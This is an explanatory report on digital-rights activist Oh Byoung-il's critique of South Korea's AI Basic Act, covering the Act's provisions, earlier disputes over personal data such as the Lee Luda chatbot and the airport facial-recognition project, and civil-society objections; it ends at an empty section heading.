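# Oh Byoung-il's digital-rights critique of South Korea's AI Basic Act

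## Who is Oh Byoung-il, and what does the AI Basic Act do?

Oh Byoung-il (오병일) is a South Korean digital-rights activist and a critic of the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on artificial intelligence. In an article for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil-society groups, he argues that the Act puts the AI industry first. He objects that it prohibits no use of AI, covers too few risky systems, sets weak penalties, and gives no rights or remedies to the people whom AI systems affect. He also writes that Korean civil society wants an AI law soon, because companies and public bodies already use AI systems that no rules cover.

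### Oh and Jinbonet

Oh has spent most of his public life with the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet. Carnegie Endowment's biography, *Byoung-il Oh*, describes him as a founding member, a full-time staff member since 1998 and president since 2019.

Jinbonet is partly an internet service provider, running web hosting, email, blogs and mailing lists for hundreds of civil-society groups and trade unions. It also campaigns on privacy, surveillance and free expression. In a 2008 interview with APC for Jinbonet's tenth anniversary, Oh traced the idea to a general strike in 1997, which had shown activists that computer networks could help them organise across borders. Participants at a labour media conference in Seoul created the network centre that same year, and it launched in 1998. Oh said the movements needed "an independent information infrastructure" because the state and media companies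 had built the existing networks and could easily use them for censorship.

Chang Yeo-kyung, who heads an allied research institute, gives state surveillance the central role in her account. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's June 2026 interview, *AI Governance and Information Rights*, she begins with Yoon Seok-yang, a soldier who in 1990 revealed floppy disks holding the military's files on civilians. That scandal led to the country's first lawsuit over the privacy of personal information, and in 1998 the Supreme Court recognised citizens' rights over their own data. She says young activists wanted both to use the new technology and to monitor how others used it. The two accounts are broadly consistent, and together they explain why an organisation that hosts mailing lists also took up the issue of databases.

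Jinbonet has long acted on those opinions, campaigning against the resident registration system, CCTV, biometric databases, location tracking and controls on online content. In 2007 it fought a bill that would have made phone companies, card firms and transit operators keep customers' records for up to a year and give them to investigators on request. Chang credits the movement with helping to win the 2005 recognition of a right to control one's personal information and the 2011 Personal Information Protection Act, though she is part of that movement and others presumably contributed. More recently, Jinbonet has worked on privacy during the COVID-19 pandemic. It and the law firm Jihyang also brought a complaint about Facebook's handling of personal information, according to APC's *South Korea*.

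Jinbonet joined APC in 2001 and hosted its Asian workshop on internet rights that year. For the twentieth anniversary, Oh told APC that the network had always supported Korean civil society when government regulation threatened it. APC has since supported Jinbonet's research on AI and published Oh's article on the Act, so much of the English-language material on him comes from an organisation with a stake in his success.

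Activists set up Chang's organisation, the Institute for Digital Rights, in 2015 with Jinbonet's support. Chang says they did so because campaigning issue by issue could no longer keep up with a fast-growing and specialised field of policy. The institute concentrates on research, policy development and public education. It often publishes with Jinbonet, so it is easy to attribute Chang's statements to Oh, or the reverse.

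Jinbonet has since changed its name to Digital Justice Network (디지털정의네트워크). APC lists it as "formerly the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet" but gives neither a date nor a reason. The change probably came around October 2025, because the organisation's website keeps its new logo in a folder for that month. The new name may reflect a focus on AI and Big Tech, which now come before privacy in the site's menu. The site's appeal for members also describes a network that stands up to Big Tech. *폭주하는 AI를 멈춰라* ("Stop the runaway AI"; min, 2026), published on the site, announced a civil-society forum on AI for November 2026. It is unclear whether Oh still leads the organisation. The Carnegie biography gives no end date for his presidency, but it uses only the old name, so it may be out of date.

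The first of the two publications that matter most for this report is Oh's chapter in *Korea's Path to Digital Leadership*, a Carnegie volume on Korean digital policy that came out ten months before the Act passed. The chapter takes the form of a school report. Feigenbaum and Nelson (2024) explain in the volume's introduction that Oh concentrated on data protection and data architecture, added AI regulation as a category of his own, and gave both government and industry a C. A C means "average" on the volume's scale, though the editors describe Oh as a harder grader than Nelson, who graded the United States.

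The second is *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights. It examines AI in public administration, policing, education and welfare, and closes with a chapter on the Act. Oh is one of five authors, but the report does not list authors by chapter, so its arguments can only be attributed to the group.

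### The Act and its dates

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, merging 19 separate bills. According to *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. Some English accounts say the law "passed" in January 2025, referring to its promulgation.

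The AI Basic Act is also called the AI Framework Act in English. The translator of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the Korean term 기본법 can be translated as "framework act" or, more literally, "basic act".

Under Article 1, the Act's purposes are to protect human rights and dignity and to help improve the quality of life, "while strengthening national competitiveness". The article has no rule for cases where these aims conflict.

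The combination is unusual. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology think tank, describes South Korea as the first country to put a national AI strategy, an industrial policy and a set of regulations into a single statute. The official table of contents, from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), has six chapters:

| Chapter | Articles | Subject |
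|---|---|---|
| I | 1–5 | Purpose, definitions, scope |
| II | 6–12 | National plan, presidential committee, policy centre, safety institute |
| III | 13–26 | Development of AI technology and support for industry |
| IV | 27–36 | Ethics, transparency, safety, high-impact AI |
| V | 37–41 | Funding, surveys, delegation of powers, investigations |
| VI | 42–43 | Penalties and administrative fines |

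Chapter III, the longest, provides for help with research, technical standards, training data, data centres, test facilities and regional clusters of AI companies. It also provides for special support for small firms and start-ups, and help for companies that want to sell abroad. Legislators have already added three articles to the chapter, including one on subsidising the cost of using AI products. Most of the rules that bind companies are in Chapter IV, from Article 31 onwards.

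Article counts are a crude measure of a law's priorities, since one strict duty can matter more than a dozen promises of support. But an outside analysis reached a similar conclusion. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, written for a Korean research institute on health and welfare, 양 (2025) found that the Act combines the European model, which stresses basic rights, with the American model, which stresses industry, and gives somewhat more weight to industry.

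### The science ministry's role

The Ministry of Science and ICT administers most of the Act. Its minister draws up a national AI plan every three years, may designate an AI policy centre and may operate an AI safety institute. The minister can also promote technical standards and support voluntary schemes that certify AI products as safe. When the Act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) presented it under three headings: a system for promoting AI, support for the industry, and a foundation of trust for high-impact and generative AI.

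The same ministry enforces the rules. It receives safety reports from companies, confirms on request whether a system counts as high-impact, investigates suspected breaches, and issues corrective orders to stop breaches or put them right.

The country's president chairs a national AI committee that sits above the ministry and deliberates on the three-year plan and the regulation of high-impact AI. Most of its members come from the private sector. An amendment promulgated two days before the Act came into force renamed the committee the National AI Strategy Committee and widened its membership and mandate.

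### Operators, users and affected persons

Nearly every duty in the Act falls on an "AI business operator". Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a Korean law firm's commentary, divides operators into companies that develop AI and companies that use it in the products or services they offer. A software firm that sells a program for scoring job applications is an operator.

A "user" is a person or body that receives the AI product or service. If a supermarket chain buys the scoring program to sort through its own applicants, the chain is the user.

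An "affected person" is someone whose life, safety or rights the system affects, whether or not they use it. In this example, that is the person who applied for a job at the supermarket.

One person can fill two of these roles. A patient who asks a health app about a symptom is its user, and the answer may well affect the patient's safety. In the hiring case, though, different parties fill the roles. This matters for the rest of the Act because several of its duties are owed to users. For example, the Act requires operators to notify users in advance that a product relies on AI, and in the hiring case that notice goes to the supermarket.

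### What counts as high-impact AI

High-impact AI is the Act's term for systems that face stricter rules. A system must pass two tests to qualify. It must have the potential to affect human life, safety or basic rights significantly, and someone must use it in one of the fields that Article 2 lists:

- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- the provision and running of health care services
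- medical devices, including digital ones
- the safe management of nuclear materials and facilities
- the analysis of biometric data, such as faces or fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments or evaluations with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- the main operations of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
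- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary education

An eleventh entry lets the government add further fields by enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in what a Korean statute leaves open.

The wording of each field largely determines which systems it covers. Face-matching software falls under the biometric entry when detectives use it to identify a suspect, but not when a phone uses the same technique to unlock for its owner. The supermarket's scoring program is in a listed field because it evaluates people for employment. A program that recommends songs is in none of them, however many people use it.

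The operator makes the first decision on whether a system qualifies. Under Article 33, it must review the system in advance and may ask the minister for confirmation if it is unsure.

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI into four levels of risk and bans the practices in the top one. The Korean Act takes a similar risk-based approach but bans no type of AI system outright, according to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024).

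### The duties and how the ministry enforces them

The transparency duty in Article 31 covers high-impact AI and generative AI, which produces text, sound, images or video. Operators must tell users in advance that a product or service uses such AI. They must also label the output of generative AI and, when that output is hard to tell from reality, as with a deepfake, make clear that AI generated it.

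Article 32 deals with safety in a narrower sense. It applies only to very large systems, defined as those trained with a total amount of computation above a threshold set by the decree. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks at each stage of the system's life, set up a system to monitor and manage them, and report the results to the minister. The threshold is separate from the high-impact category, so a hospital's diagnostic tool could be high-impact but fall far below the threshold, while a giant general-purpose chatbot could exceed it without being high-impact.

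Article 34 sets out a longer list of duties for operators of high-impact AI. They must have a plan for managing risks and another for protecting users, be able to explain the system, including an overview of its training data, put people in charge of overseeing it, and keep documents showing what they have done. Under Article 35, which is worded more softly, operators must "endeavor" to assess the system's effect on people's basic rights. They also have an incentive to do so, because public bodies buying high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed this way. Under Article 36, foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea.

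If the minister learns of a possible breach, the ministry can demand documents or send officials to investigate, and can then issue a corrective order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars. According to Shin & Kim, it applies to three failures: not telling users in advance that a service relies on AI, not appointing a domestic representative, and not obeying an order. Failing to write a risk plan is not on that list, so if the firm behind the supermarket's scoring program never wrote one, the ministry would have to find out and order the firm to produce it, and could impose a fine only if the firm disobeyed.

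## What did earlier disputes over personal data lead Oh to demand?

In three earlier disputes over personal data, Oh and Jinbonet had asked for much of what they later wanted from an AI law. The disputes concerned amendments passed in 2020, a chatbot built on private messages, and a government project that gave companies access to travellers' facial data. Jinbonet worked in coalitions, and Chang Yeo-kyung often spoke for them. Oh shares the demands that came out of these disputes, but they are hard to attribute to him personally.

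### The Data 3 Laws

In January 2020 the National Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act and the laws on credit information and information networks. The amendments, which Koreans call the Data 3 Laws, mainly introduced rules for pseudonymised data, which is personal data altered so that it does not identify anyone without additional information. For example, a phone company can replace each customer's name and number with a code, keep the age, district and call history, and store the key to the codes separately.

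Article 28-2 of the amended data-protection law then lets the company process those records without its customers' consent. The English text of *Special Cases concerning Pseudonymized Information* lists the permitted purposes as statistics, scientific research and "archiving purposes in the public interest, etc." If the company gives the records to someone else, it must leave out anything that could identify an individual. Companies can also combine data across telecoms, finance and retail, as The Asia Business Daily explained in *The Passage of the 'Data 3 Act' and Remaining Challenges*.

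The case for the laws was largely economic. The Korea Legislation Research Institute, in *Ex-ante Evaluation of Data Protection Bill and Data Economy*, starts from the government's policy, announced in August 2018, of building a data-driven economy. The institute considered data-protection law the most important legislation to change. A bank with millions of old customer records can't easily ask every customer about a use that nobody had thought of when they signed up. But the package was more than deregulation. 金 (2022), in *韓国における 2020 年データ三法をめぐる評価と課題*, says the package's aims included an independent privacy regulator and preparation for the European Union's assessment of Korean data protection.

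Civic groups had accepted part of this. According to Shin & Kim's *‘데이터 3법’ 소관 상임위원회 통과* (2019), they agreed with industry, lawyers and officials at two government "hackathons" in early 2018 to introduce rules on pseudonymised data. Legislators filed the bills that November, but disagreement between the parties and opposition from civic groups held them up in committee for about a year.

Much of that opposition concerned the meaning of "scientific research". The law's definition includes technology development and privately funded research, so a phone company could plausibly use the exception to build a model that predicts which customers will miss a payment. Jinbonet and its allies objected that an exception suited to scholarship would permit product development. Defenders could fairly reply that the wording closely follows a recital in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but European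 law also generally lets people object to research on their data, while the Korean amendments removed the comparable right once a company had pseudonymised the records.

Neither side was happy with the result. Choi Young-ae, who then chaired the Human Rights Commission, complained that the Assembly had not discussed human rights enough before passing the laws (Jeong, *Choi Young-ae, Human Rights Commissioner, "Concerns Over Personal Data Misuse"*). Four months later, companies were protesting that the enforcement decree was too restrictive. "If that's the case, why revise the law?" one critic asked in Jo's *Data 3 Laws Hindered by Enforcement Decree... Setback to 'Digital New Deal'*.

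The courts then had to decide whether customers could object before a company pseudonymised their data. Korean law lets people make a company stop processing their personal data, but this right does not cover records that are already pseudonymised. Because pseudonymisation starts with records that still identify people, a customer might be able to object to that step. Some courts accepted this distinction. Kim Hyun-kyung argues against it in a law article on pseudonymisation and the right to stop processing, because the exception for pseudonymised data only works if pseudonymising the data and using it count as a single process. Kim also thinks that pseudonymised data affects people much less than other personal data does.

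Subscribers of SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, won in two lower courts based on the distinction that Kim criticises. In July 2025 the Supreme Court overturned those rulings, holding that the right to stop processing does not extend to pseudonymisation. That left customers with very little say once a company decides its project is research.

### The Lee Luda chatbot

In December 2020, the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It was unusually good at small talk because it drew on real conversations. These came from Science of Love, another Scatter Lab app, to which people uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service, to learn what the messages revealed about a relationship. Scatter Lab used the chats to train its language model. It also put some of them in a database from which the chatbot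 picked its replies, so the chatbot could send a stranger a sentence that someone had written to a partner.

Users soon published examples of the chatbot making hateful remarks about minorities, and others complained about the use of their messages. Civic groups argued that Scatter Lab had never obtained valid consent. According to The Asia Business Daily, Science of Love had told people that they agreed to its privacy policy by logging in, but the groups said the law requires separate consent for each item. Each chat also involved at least one other person, who might never have opened the app.

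Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service in January 2021. It said it had deleted all numbers, including those in phone numbers and addresses, and all English text that might belong to an email address. It also promised a clearer consent procedure, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. Those deletions would not remove a name written in Korean or an account of a quarrel that the other person would recognise.

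In February, Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights, the lawyers' group Minbyun and others asked the Human Rights Commission to investigate and recommend policy, as Lee reported in *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology"... Civic Group Files Complaint*. The Commission published human-rights guidelines on AI in May 2022, but they were not binding. Civic groups had already said that ethics should not depend on a company's goodwill, and they wanted "realistic and clear legal norms".

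The privacy regulator acted more quickly. In April 2021, about 100 days after opening its investigation, it found eight violations and imposed corrective orders and penalties totalling 103.3 million won. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* called this the first sanction on an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal data. The law firm Shin & Kim told clients that the regulator had found "new service development" too vague a purpose for valid consent, and that Scatter Lab had broken the law by sharing chats from its reply database without pseudonymising them. The firm expected the decision to create considerable regulatory risk for other companies that train AI on large amounts of text, speech or video.

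The penalties went to the state, so users who wanted compensation had to sue. In 2025 a Seoul district court awarded some of them modest damages.

Of the three disputes, existing law worked best in the Scatter Lab case. The regulator could identify the company, read its consent notice and impose a fine. But it could act only on the data, so its decision punished the way Scatter Lab had obtained and handled the chats. Data-protection law offered little to a person the chatbot had insulted.

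### The immigration project

Three months before Scatter Lab's penalty, the government was already well into a much larger project, an AI system to identify and track people at airport immigration checkpoints. The Ministry of Justice and the science ministry had begun developing it in April 2019. The government mentioned the project in a press release that year but did not disclose its structure, scope or how it collected data, as Biometric Update noted in *Seoul shares face biometrics of 170M travelers with private firms*. Most people learned of it in October 2021, through press reports and a parliamentary audit.

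By then companies had used about 170 million records of Korean and foreign travellers to train facial-recognition software, in a laboratory the government had set up. Chang and colleagues report that the records included faces, passport numbers, nationality, birth year and gender. They count 12 companies, but the number is 24 in a later press report.

The figure for Koreans, 57.6 million, is larger than the country's population of about 52 million because it counts images rather than people. Hankyoreh, in *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process* (2021), quoted the Ministry of Justice's phrase "units of facial data". 손, a reporter for the legal newspaper 한국법률일보, reported Chang's explanation that the data came from border crossings over more than a decade, so someone who flew every month would appear many times. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Insights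 from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea*, write of more than 170 million "individuals", which is probably a mistake. Nobody has published the number of people involved.

The project had an industrial purpose from the start. Chang and colleagues quote the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, a body under the science ministry, which valued the Ministry of Justice's face data at between 500 billion and 1 trillion won. The agency explained that without this data, companies would need each person's consent and might pay 20,000 to 100,000 won per face. It expected the technology to spread to banking and shopping.

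#### Checking one face or searching millions

The legal dispute centred on two uses of facial recognition. At a passport gate, a one-to-one check compares a traveller's face with the image on record for that traveller to confirm that they match. In one-to-many identification, a camera captures a face and the system searches a whole database to identify the person. The traveller need not present a passport or even know that the search is happening.

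The difference also affects accuracy. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. It would almost never make that mistake at a passport gate, but a search through 57.6 million images would produce about 58 false matches.

The privacy regulator found the project largely lawful. According to Lee and colleagues, it treated a photograph of a face as ordinary personal information, but the measurements that software extracts from it as sensitive information, which an organisation may process only with consent or when another statute requires or permits it. The Ministry of Justice had no consent, but the regulator decided that the Immigration Act permitted the processing because it lets officials collect and use biometric data at the border. The regulator also reasoned that training an AI system for border inspections fell within the original purpose, because the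 Act aims at safe border control and allows machines to carry out inspections.

Chang and colleagues read the Immigration Act more narrowly. It lets officers use biometrics for entry and departure inspections, which in their view means one-to-one checks. They do not think the Act permits developing software that tracks people through an airport.

Chang had also attacked the government's claim that it was merely outsourcing work, at a press conference in January 2022 that 손 covered. She said that more than ten companies had improved their products with the data and many had obtained patents, although the ministry planned to choose only one supplier. She asked how the others could count as contractors. The regulator's reasoning doesn't seem to me to cover them, since a company that never wins the contract has done nothing for the border.

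Park Joo-min, the lawmaker who obtained the ministry's figures, criticised the project but told Hankyoreh that such a system might help somewhat with immigration checks and airport security. The regulator was stricter about a second part of the project, in which the ministry had installed hundreds of cameras at airports to detect "abnormal behaviour". It held that recognising faces or movements on the footage would need a separate legal basis. But it did not rule on whether the ministry had broken the law, because the project had stopped before anyone used the footage.

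The regulator penalized the ministry only for its delay in notifying people that it had outsourced the processing. The fine was 1 million won, about a hundredth of what Scatter Lab had paid.

#### The search for a remedy

About 20 Korean and foreign travellers, with help from civic groups, asked the Ministry of Justice whether it had used their data. The ministry refused to answer, saying it could not identify individuals from faces alone. That reason seems inconsistent with its work on a system to identify people by their faces, especially if the records included passport numbers.

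The travellers took the refusal to a mediation committee, which dismissed the case because the ministry had already destroyed the training data and closed the laboratory. Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights, Minbyun and the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy also asked the state auditor to investigate. According to 한국법률일보, they complained that the government had neither notified travellers nor obtained their consent. The auditor closed the case, citing insufficient grounds.

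The remaining option was the Constitutional Court. Chang and colleagues date the civic groups' complaint to July 2022, while The Asia Business Daily, in *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data to Private AI*, reports two petitions between December 2021 and July 2022. The applicants argued that the project had violated their dignity, privacy and right to control information about themselves.

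On 26 February 2026 the court unanimously dismissed the case without ruling on any of this. It reasoned that the project had stopped using the data in December 2021 and the ministry had destroyed it in March 2022, so the applicants no longer had an interest for the court to protect. The justice minister had also told the court that no similar project was planned, and the court saw no concrete risk of a repeat.

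The campaign still had some effect, as the court acknowledged that the project ended amid a controversy that the press and civil society had raised. Destroying the data prevented any further use of it, but also caused the mediation case and then the constitutional case to fail. No court has decided whether the government may use personal data this way, so the only official answer on the merits is the regulator's finding that it may.

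### Legal basis, notice, access and remedy

The demand for a clear legal basis comes most directly from the airport dispute. If a general reference to border inspections can authorise training a tracking system, almost any agency can find similar authority in its own statute. Chang and colleagues prefer the approach of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which in 2023 struck down two states' rules on automated police analysis of stored data. The court held that police need additional legal grounds to run such analysis, even on data they already hold lawfully. South Korea's Human Rights Commission took a similar line on facial recognition in January 2023, when it asked the government to hold off using it in public institutions until a law was in place, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea privacy watchdog warns against public facial recognition deployments*.

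Some in the movement wanted to go further and ban certain uses. At the January 2022 press conference, Jinbonet activist Kim Min pointed to European moves to ban facial recognition in public places in principle, according to 한국법률일보. A legal basis would not satisfy that demand, since a law can explicitly authorise mass surveillance.

Notice matters because people cannot object to a system they have never heard of. The airport project ran for two and a half years before most travellers could have known about it. Chang and colleagues want the government to keep a register of the AI systems that public bodies use and assess how those systems affect human rights. They argue that the case for strict rules is stronger in the public sector because citizens have no alternative provider. Travellers who distrust a border system, for example, cannot stop using it as they could a chatbot.

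Access would let people find out whether a system had used their data. Korean law already gives people a similar right over decisions. They can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, and can demand an explanation of it. But the law exempts a class of automated administrative decisions, and the right would not have helped the travellers, because the companies were training software on their faces and had not yet decided anything about them.

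The airport case most strongly supports the demand for remedy. The travellers went to the ministry, a mediation committee, the state auditor and the Constitutional Court, and none of them ruled on whether the project had violated their rights. In their chapter on policing, Chang and colleagues call for an independent body to examine a system's data and algorithms, take part from the planning stage and provide redress for violations. A body involved that early could inspect the training data before an agency could delete it.

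## Why did Oh and Jinbonet oppose the bills and the Act as passed?

On 14 February 2023, a subcommittee of the National Assembly's science committee passed an AI bill based on the principle of "permit first, regulate later". It would have let companies develop and sell AI by default, with the state restricting it only afterwards. The company that made the supermarket's scoring program could have sold it immediately, and anyone who wanted limits on it would have had to point to harm it had already done. Rejected applicants could rarely have done that, because they wouldn't have seen how the program scored them or anyone else.

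Oh set out his objection in an article for APC written before the April 2024 general election. He traced the principle to the government's national AI strategy of December 2019, which relied mainly on a code of ethics to guide companies in regulating themselves. He wrote that the bill contained no obligations or penalties to make providers control risks, and no remedies for people harmed by AI.

Oh was probably too sweeping about obligations. Chang and colleagues describe the ruling party's 2024 bill as much the same as the earlier one, apart from the missing principle. Jinbonet and three allied groups quoted the 2024 bill at length in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* ("Civil society's opinion on the AI bills", October 2024). The bill listed duties for operators of high-risk AI, such as making a risk plan and ensuring human oversight, but attached no penalties to them.

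The science ministry, which Chang and colleagues say effectively led the drafting, answered the critics in writing in April 2023. That August the Human Rights Commission advised the Speaker to remove the principle and add rules against discrimination and human-rights violations, including human-rights impact assessments. The ministry eventually removed the principle and presented this as a response to civil society, but did not add the stronger duties the critics wanted. According to Chang and colleagues, it told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views".

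Removing the clause had a limited effect, because a company can generally sell a hiring program without permission even if no statute says so. The clause mainly gave companies an argument against officials who later wanted to intervene. Without it, the bill still promoted the industry and required little of companies in return.

Oh acknowledged that public opinion strongly favoured domestic technology companies such as Naver and Kakao, which were both building large AI models. Even so, the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

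### Nineteen bills become one

Legislators in the new Assembly began filing AI bills almost immediately. Civil-society groups asked for a special committee because AI affects areas well outside the science committee's field, such as welfare and policing. The science committee kept responsibility for the bills and held a public hearing on 24 September 2024.

The coalition's October opinion reviewed 11 of the bills, and two of them contained much of what Jinbonet wanted. Kwon Chil-seung's bill had an article on prohibited AI, although it left the government to decide which types to prohibit. Hwang Hee's bill gave users of high-risk AI the right to demand an explanation, to object or refuse, and to request relevant documents. Two other bills still contained "permit first, regulate later". Shin & Kim's list includes all four among the 19 bills that the committee merged. None of these provisions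 survived, so the merger removed the proposals that each side most disliked.

Digital-rights groups including Jinbonet also drafted their own bill in 2023 and presented it that November at a forum funded by APC. It aimed to prevent harm from AI and to set up procedures for redress when harm occurred. No legislator introduced it, so the groups filed it as a petition on 3 December 2024 through the Democratic Party lawmaker Kim Nam-geun.

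By then it was too late to influence the vote. Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that the science committee had unanimously approved its merged bill on 26 November. Chang and colleagues present the petition as groundwork for later amendments. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The AI bill nevertheless cleared the Judiciary Committee on 17 December and the full Assembly on 26 December.

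After the vote, Oh complained in an article for APC that the bill had gone through only two review subcommittee meetings. He also wrote that "no lawmakers fought to protect citizens' safety and human rights", which is unfair to Kwon and Hwang, and to the Judiciary Committee members who attacked the national security exemption. Chang Yeo-kyung went further in her 2026 interview with the Heinrich Böll Foundation, saying the ministry-led process had excluded civil society. The groups had in fact exchanged papers with the ministry and submitted detailed opinions, but they had little influence on the main rules.

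### Seven objections and some concessions

Chang and colleagues list seven objections to the Act as passed. Oh makes six of them under his own name in the APC article, omitting only the one about impact assessments. The critics often measure the Act against the EU's AI Act, so the table compares the two laws, using the EU text as adopted in 2024.

| Objection | AI Basic Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
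| No banned uses | No bans | Bans listed practices, such as social scoring |
| Narrow high-impact list | Ten fields, plus any that the decree adds | Longer list, including migration, courts and elections |
| Weak penalties | Fines of up to 30 million won | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, less for other breaches |
| No concrete rights or remedies | Explanation as a principle; complaints to the ministry | Right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions; complaints to a regulator |
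| No training-data disclosure | No duty to publish | Public summary for general-purpose models |
| Weak impact assessment | Duty to "endeavor" | Compulsory for public bodies and some private users of high-risk AI |
| Defence and security exemption | Exempt, as the decree specifies | Also exempt |

Chang and colleagues also credit the Act with several improvements on the ruling party's bill. The Act defines affected persons and lets them file complaints. It also gives the ministry power to investigate and issue corrective orders, strengthens the labelling rules for deepfakes, and counts pupil assessment as high-impact.

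It also adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system. The coalition had asked for this narrower definition in October, arguing that the one in most of the bills was broad enough to cover ordinary software, such as the translation programs that came before neural networks.

The government argued that AI adoption had only just begun, so South Korea should first make its companies competitive and could add rules gradually. Oh replied that companies and public bodies were already using AI to select job applicants, that police had reportedly finished testing cameras meant to track people and predict crime, and that AI textbooks might collect too much information about pupils. He argued that the Act failed to address these concerns.

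His examples show that waiting causes harm, but the Act partly covers them. Its high-impact list includes hiring and pupil assessment, and the biometric entry covers cameras that analyse faces to find a suspect. His case is stronger on what the Act requires of operators in these areas and on what an applicant or pupil can do about a bad result.

### Bans and the high-impact list

According to Chang and colleagues, the government opposed bans because only the EU had them and because they could hold back industry. The first argument is weak because South Korea was about to become the second jurisdiction with a comprehensive AI law. The EU was the only precedent, and it had chosen to ban some uses.

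The second objection deserves more weight, because a badly worded ban can prohibit useful products. The coalition answered that late bans also hurt industry. A company that has spent years building a system will fight a ban on it, and may lose its investment if the ban passes anyway. The coalition's examples from the EU list were systems that few Korean firms would openly defend, such as social scoring and databases of faces scraped from the internet. But the EU list also included predictive policing and live facial recognition, which are closer to what Korean police and immigration officials had been developing.

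양 (2025), of the Korea Labor Institute, reached a similar conclusion to the critics, finding no effective way in the Act to stop AI that could violate basic rights before it does so.

The objection to the high-impact list is harder to judge. Chang and colleagues say that it is unclear whether the list covers several uses:

- biometric analysis outside criminal investigations
- investigation and prosecution more generally
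- emotion recognition
- rulings by courts and government bodies
- the running of communications networks
- attempts to influence elections
- AI that affects the safety of products

Some of these cases are indeed unclear. The entry on hiring probably covers an employer that reads applicants' emotions from video interviews, but probably not a shop that reads its customers' emotions. The entry on public bodies might cover prosecutors, since they are public officials whose decisions affect people, but its examples come from public services, such as checking eligibility and collecting charges. A program that targets voters with tailored messages fits none of the ten fields.

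The government can extend the list by decree, which the coalition disliked because the category carries serious duties and, in its view, belonged in the statute. Kang Do-hyun, a vice-minister at the science ministry, had told the committee in September that the EU's method of listing uses caused difficulties in enforcement, according to Yang's account of the minutes. But the Korean Act also lists uses, though in fewer and broader entries. Broad entries go out of date more slowly, but they leave operators and affected people less certain whether the rules apply.

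### What a breach can cost

Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate if it discovers or suspects a breach, or if someone complains. For most duties, a company can be fined only if it then disobeys a corrective order, however long it had already been in breach.

Chang and colleagues are therefore right that breaching the special duties on high-impact AI carries no direct penalty. The same is true of the rule on labelling deepfakes. A high-impact operator can be fined immediately for failing to tell users about the AI in advance, but not for failing to manage the risk.

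The maximum fine, 30 million won, is also low by Korean standards. The start-up Scatter Lab paid more than three times as much under data-protection law over its Lee Luda chatbot.

The ministry had argued that penalties needed a social consensus. The coalition called this argument empty, since the same could be said of every other provision. But it admitted that the bills' duties were too vague to punish fairly, and it wanted more precise duties alongside the penalties. This admission gives some support to the Assembly's approach, in which an order comes before a fine. The order tells a company exactly what it must do, so a later fine does not punish it for misreading a loose phrase such as "user protection". But the ministry must first learn of the breach, and the people best placed to report it may not know that AI was involved.

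Park Jun-tae of the ruling People Power Party objected even to the investigation power because it had not been in the original bills, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The think tank ITIF later argued that the Act's labelling and reporting duties add more paperwork than accountability. Jinbonet would reject ITIF's preference for lighter rules, but it too doubts that the duties make companies accountable.

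### An explanation, but from whom?

Article 3 provides that affected persons should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main reasons behind an AI system's result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Chang and colleagues count this as an improvement but object that the Act contains no provisions on affected persons' rights and remedies. The two statements are compatible because Article 3 sets out basic principles and does not specify who must give the explanation, set a deadline or penalize refusal.

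A rejected applicant at the supermarket could try to rely on it, but the Act's duties fall on the developer of the scoring program, not on the supermarket. The developer must have a plan for explaining the program's results but may never have dealt with the applicant. She could complain to the ministry, which might investigate the developer and order it to improve its plan, but nobody would have to reconsider her application or compensate her.

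The coalition had warned about this gap in October. It asked whether a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI counts as an operator or a user, and whether someone whom a welfare agency assesses with AI counts as a user at all. It proposed separate duties for organisations that use AI on other people, including a duty to inform those people or explain decisions to them. Even Hwang Hee's bill, the best of the 11 on this point, gave rights to "users", so the coalition doubted it would protect people in the applicant's position.

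The coalition also objected to limiting explanations to what is technically possible. Under that wording, an operator has to explain less about a system that is harder to explain. The coalition asked who would be responsible if someone used an unexplainable system for an important decision.

Data-protection law fills part of the gap by giving people a right to demand an explanation of fully automated decisions. But the decision is no longer fully automated if a manager at the supermarket looks at the scores and makes the final choice, which is probably how many employers would use such a program.

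### Training data and impact assessments

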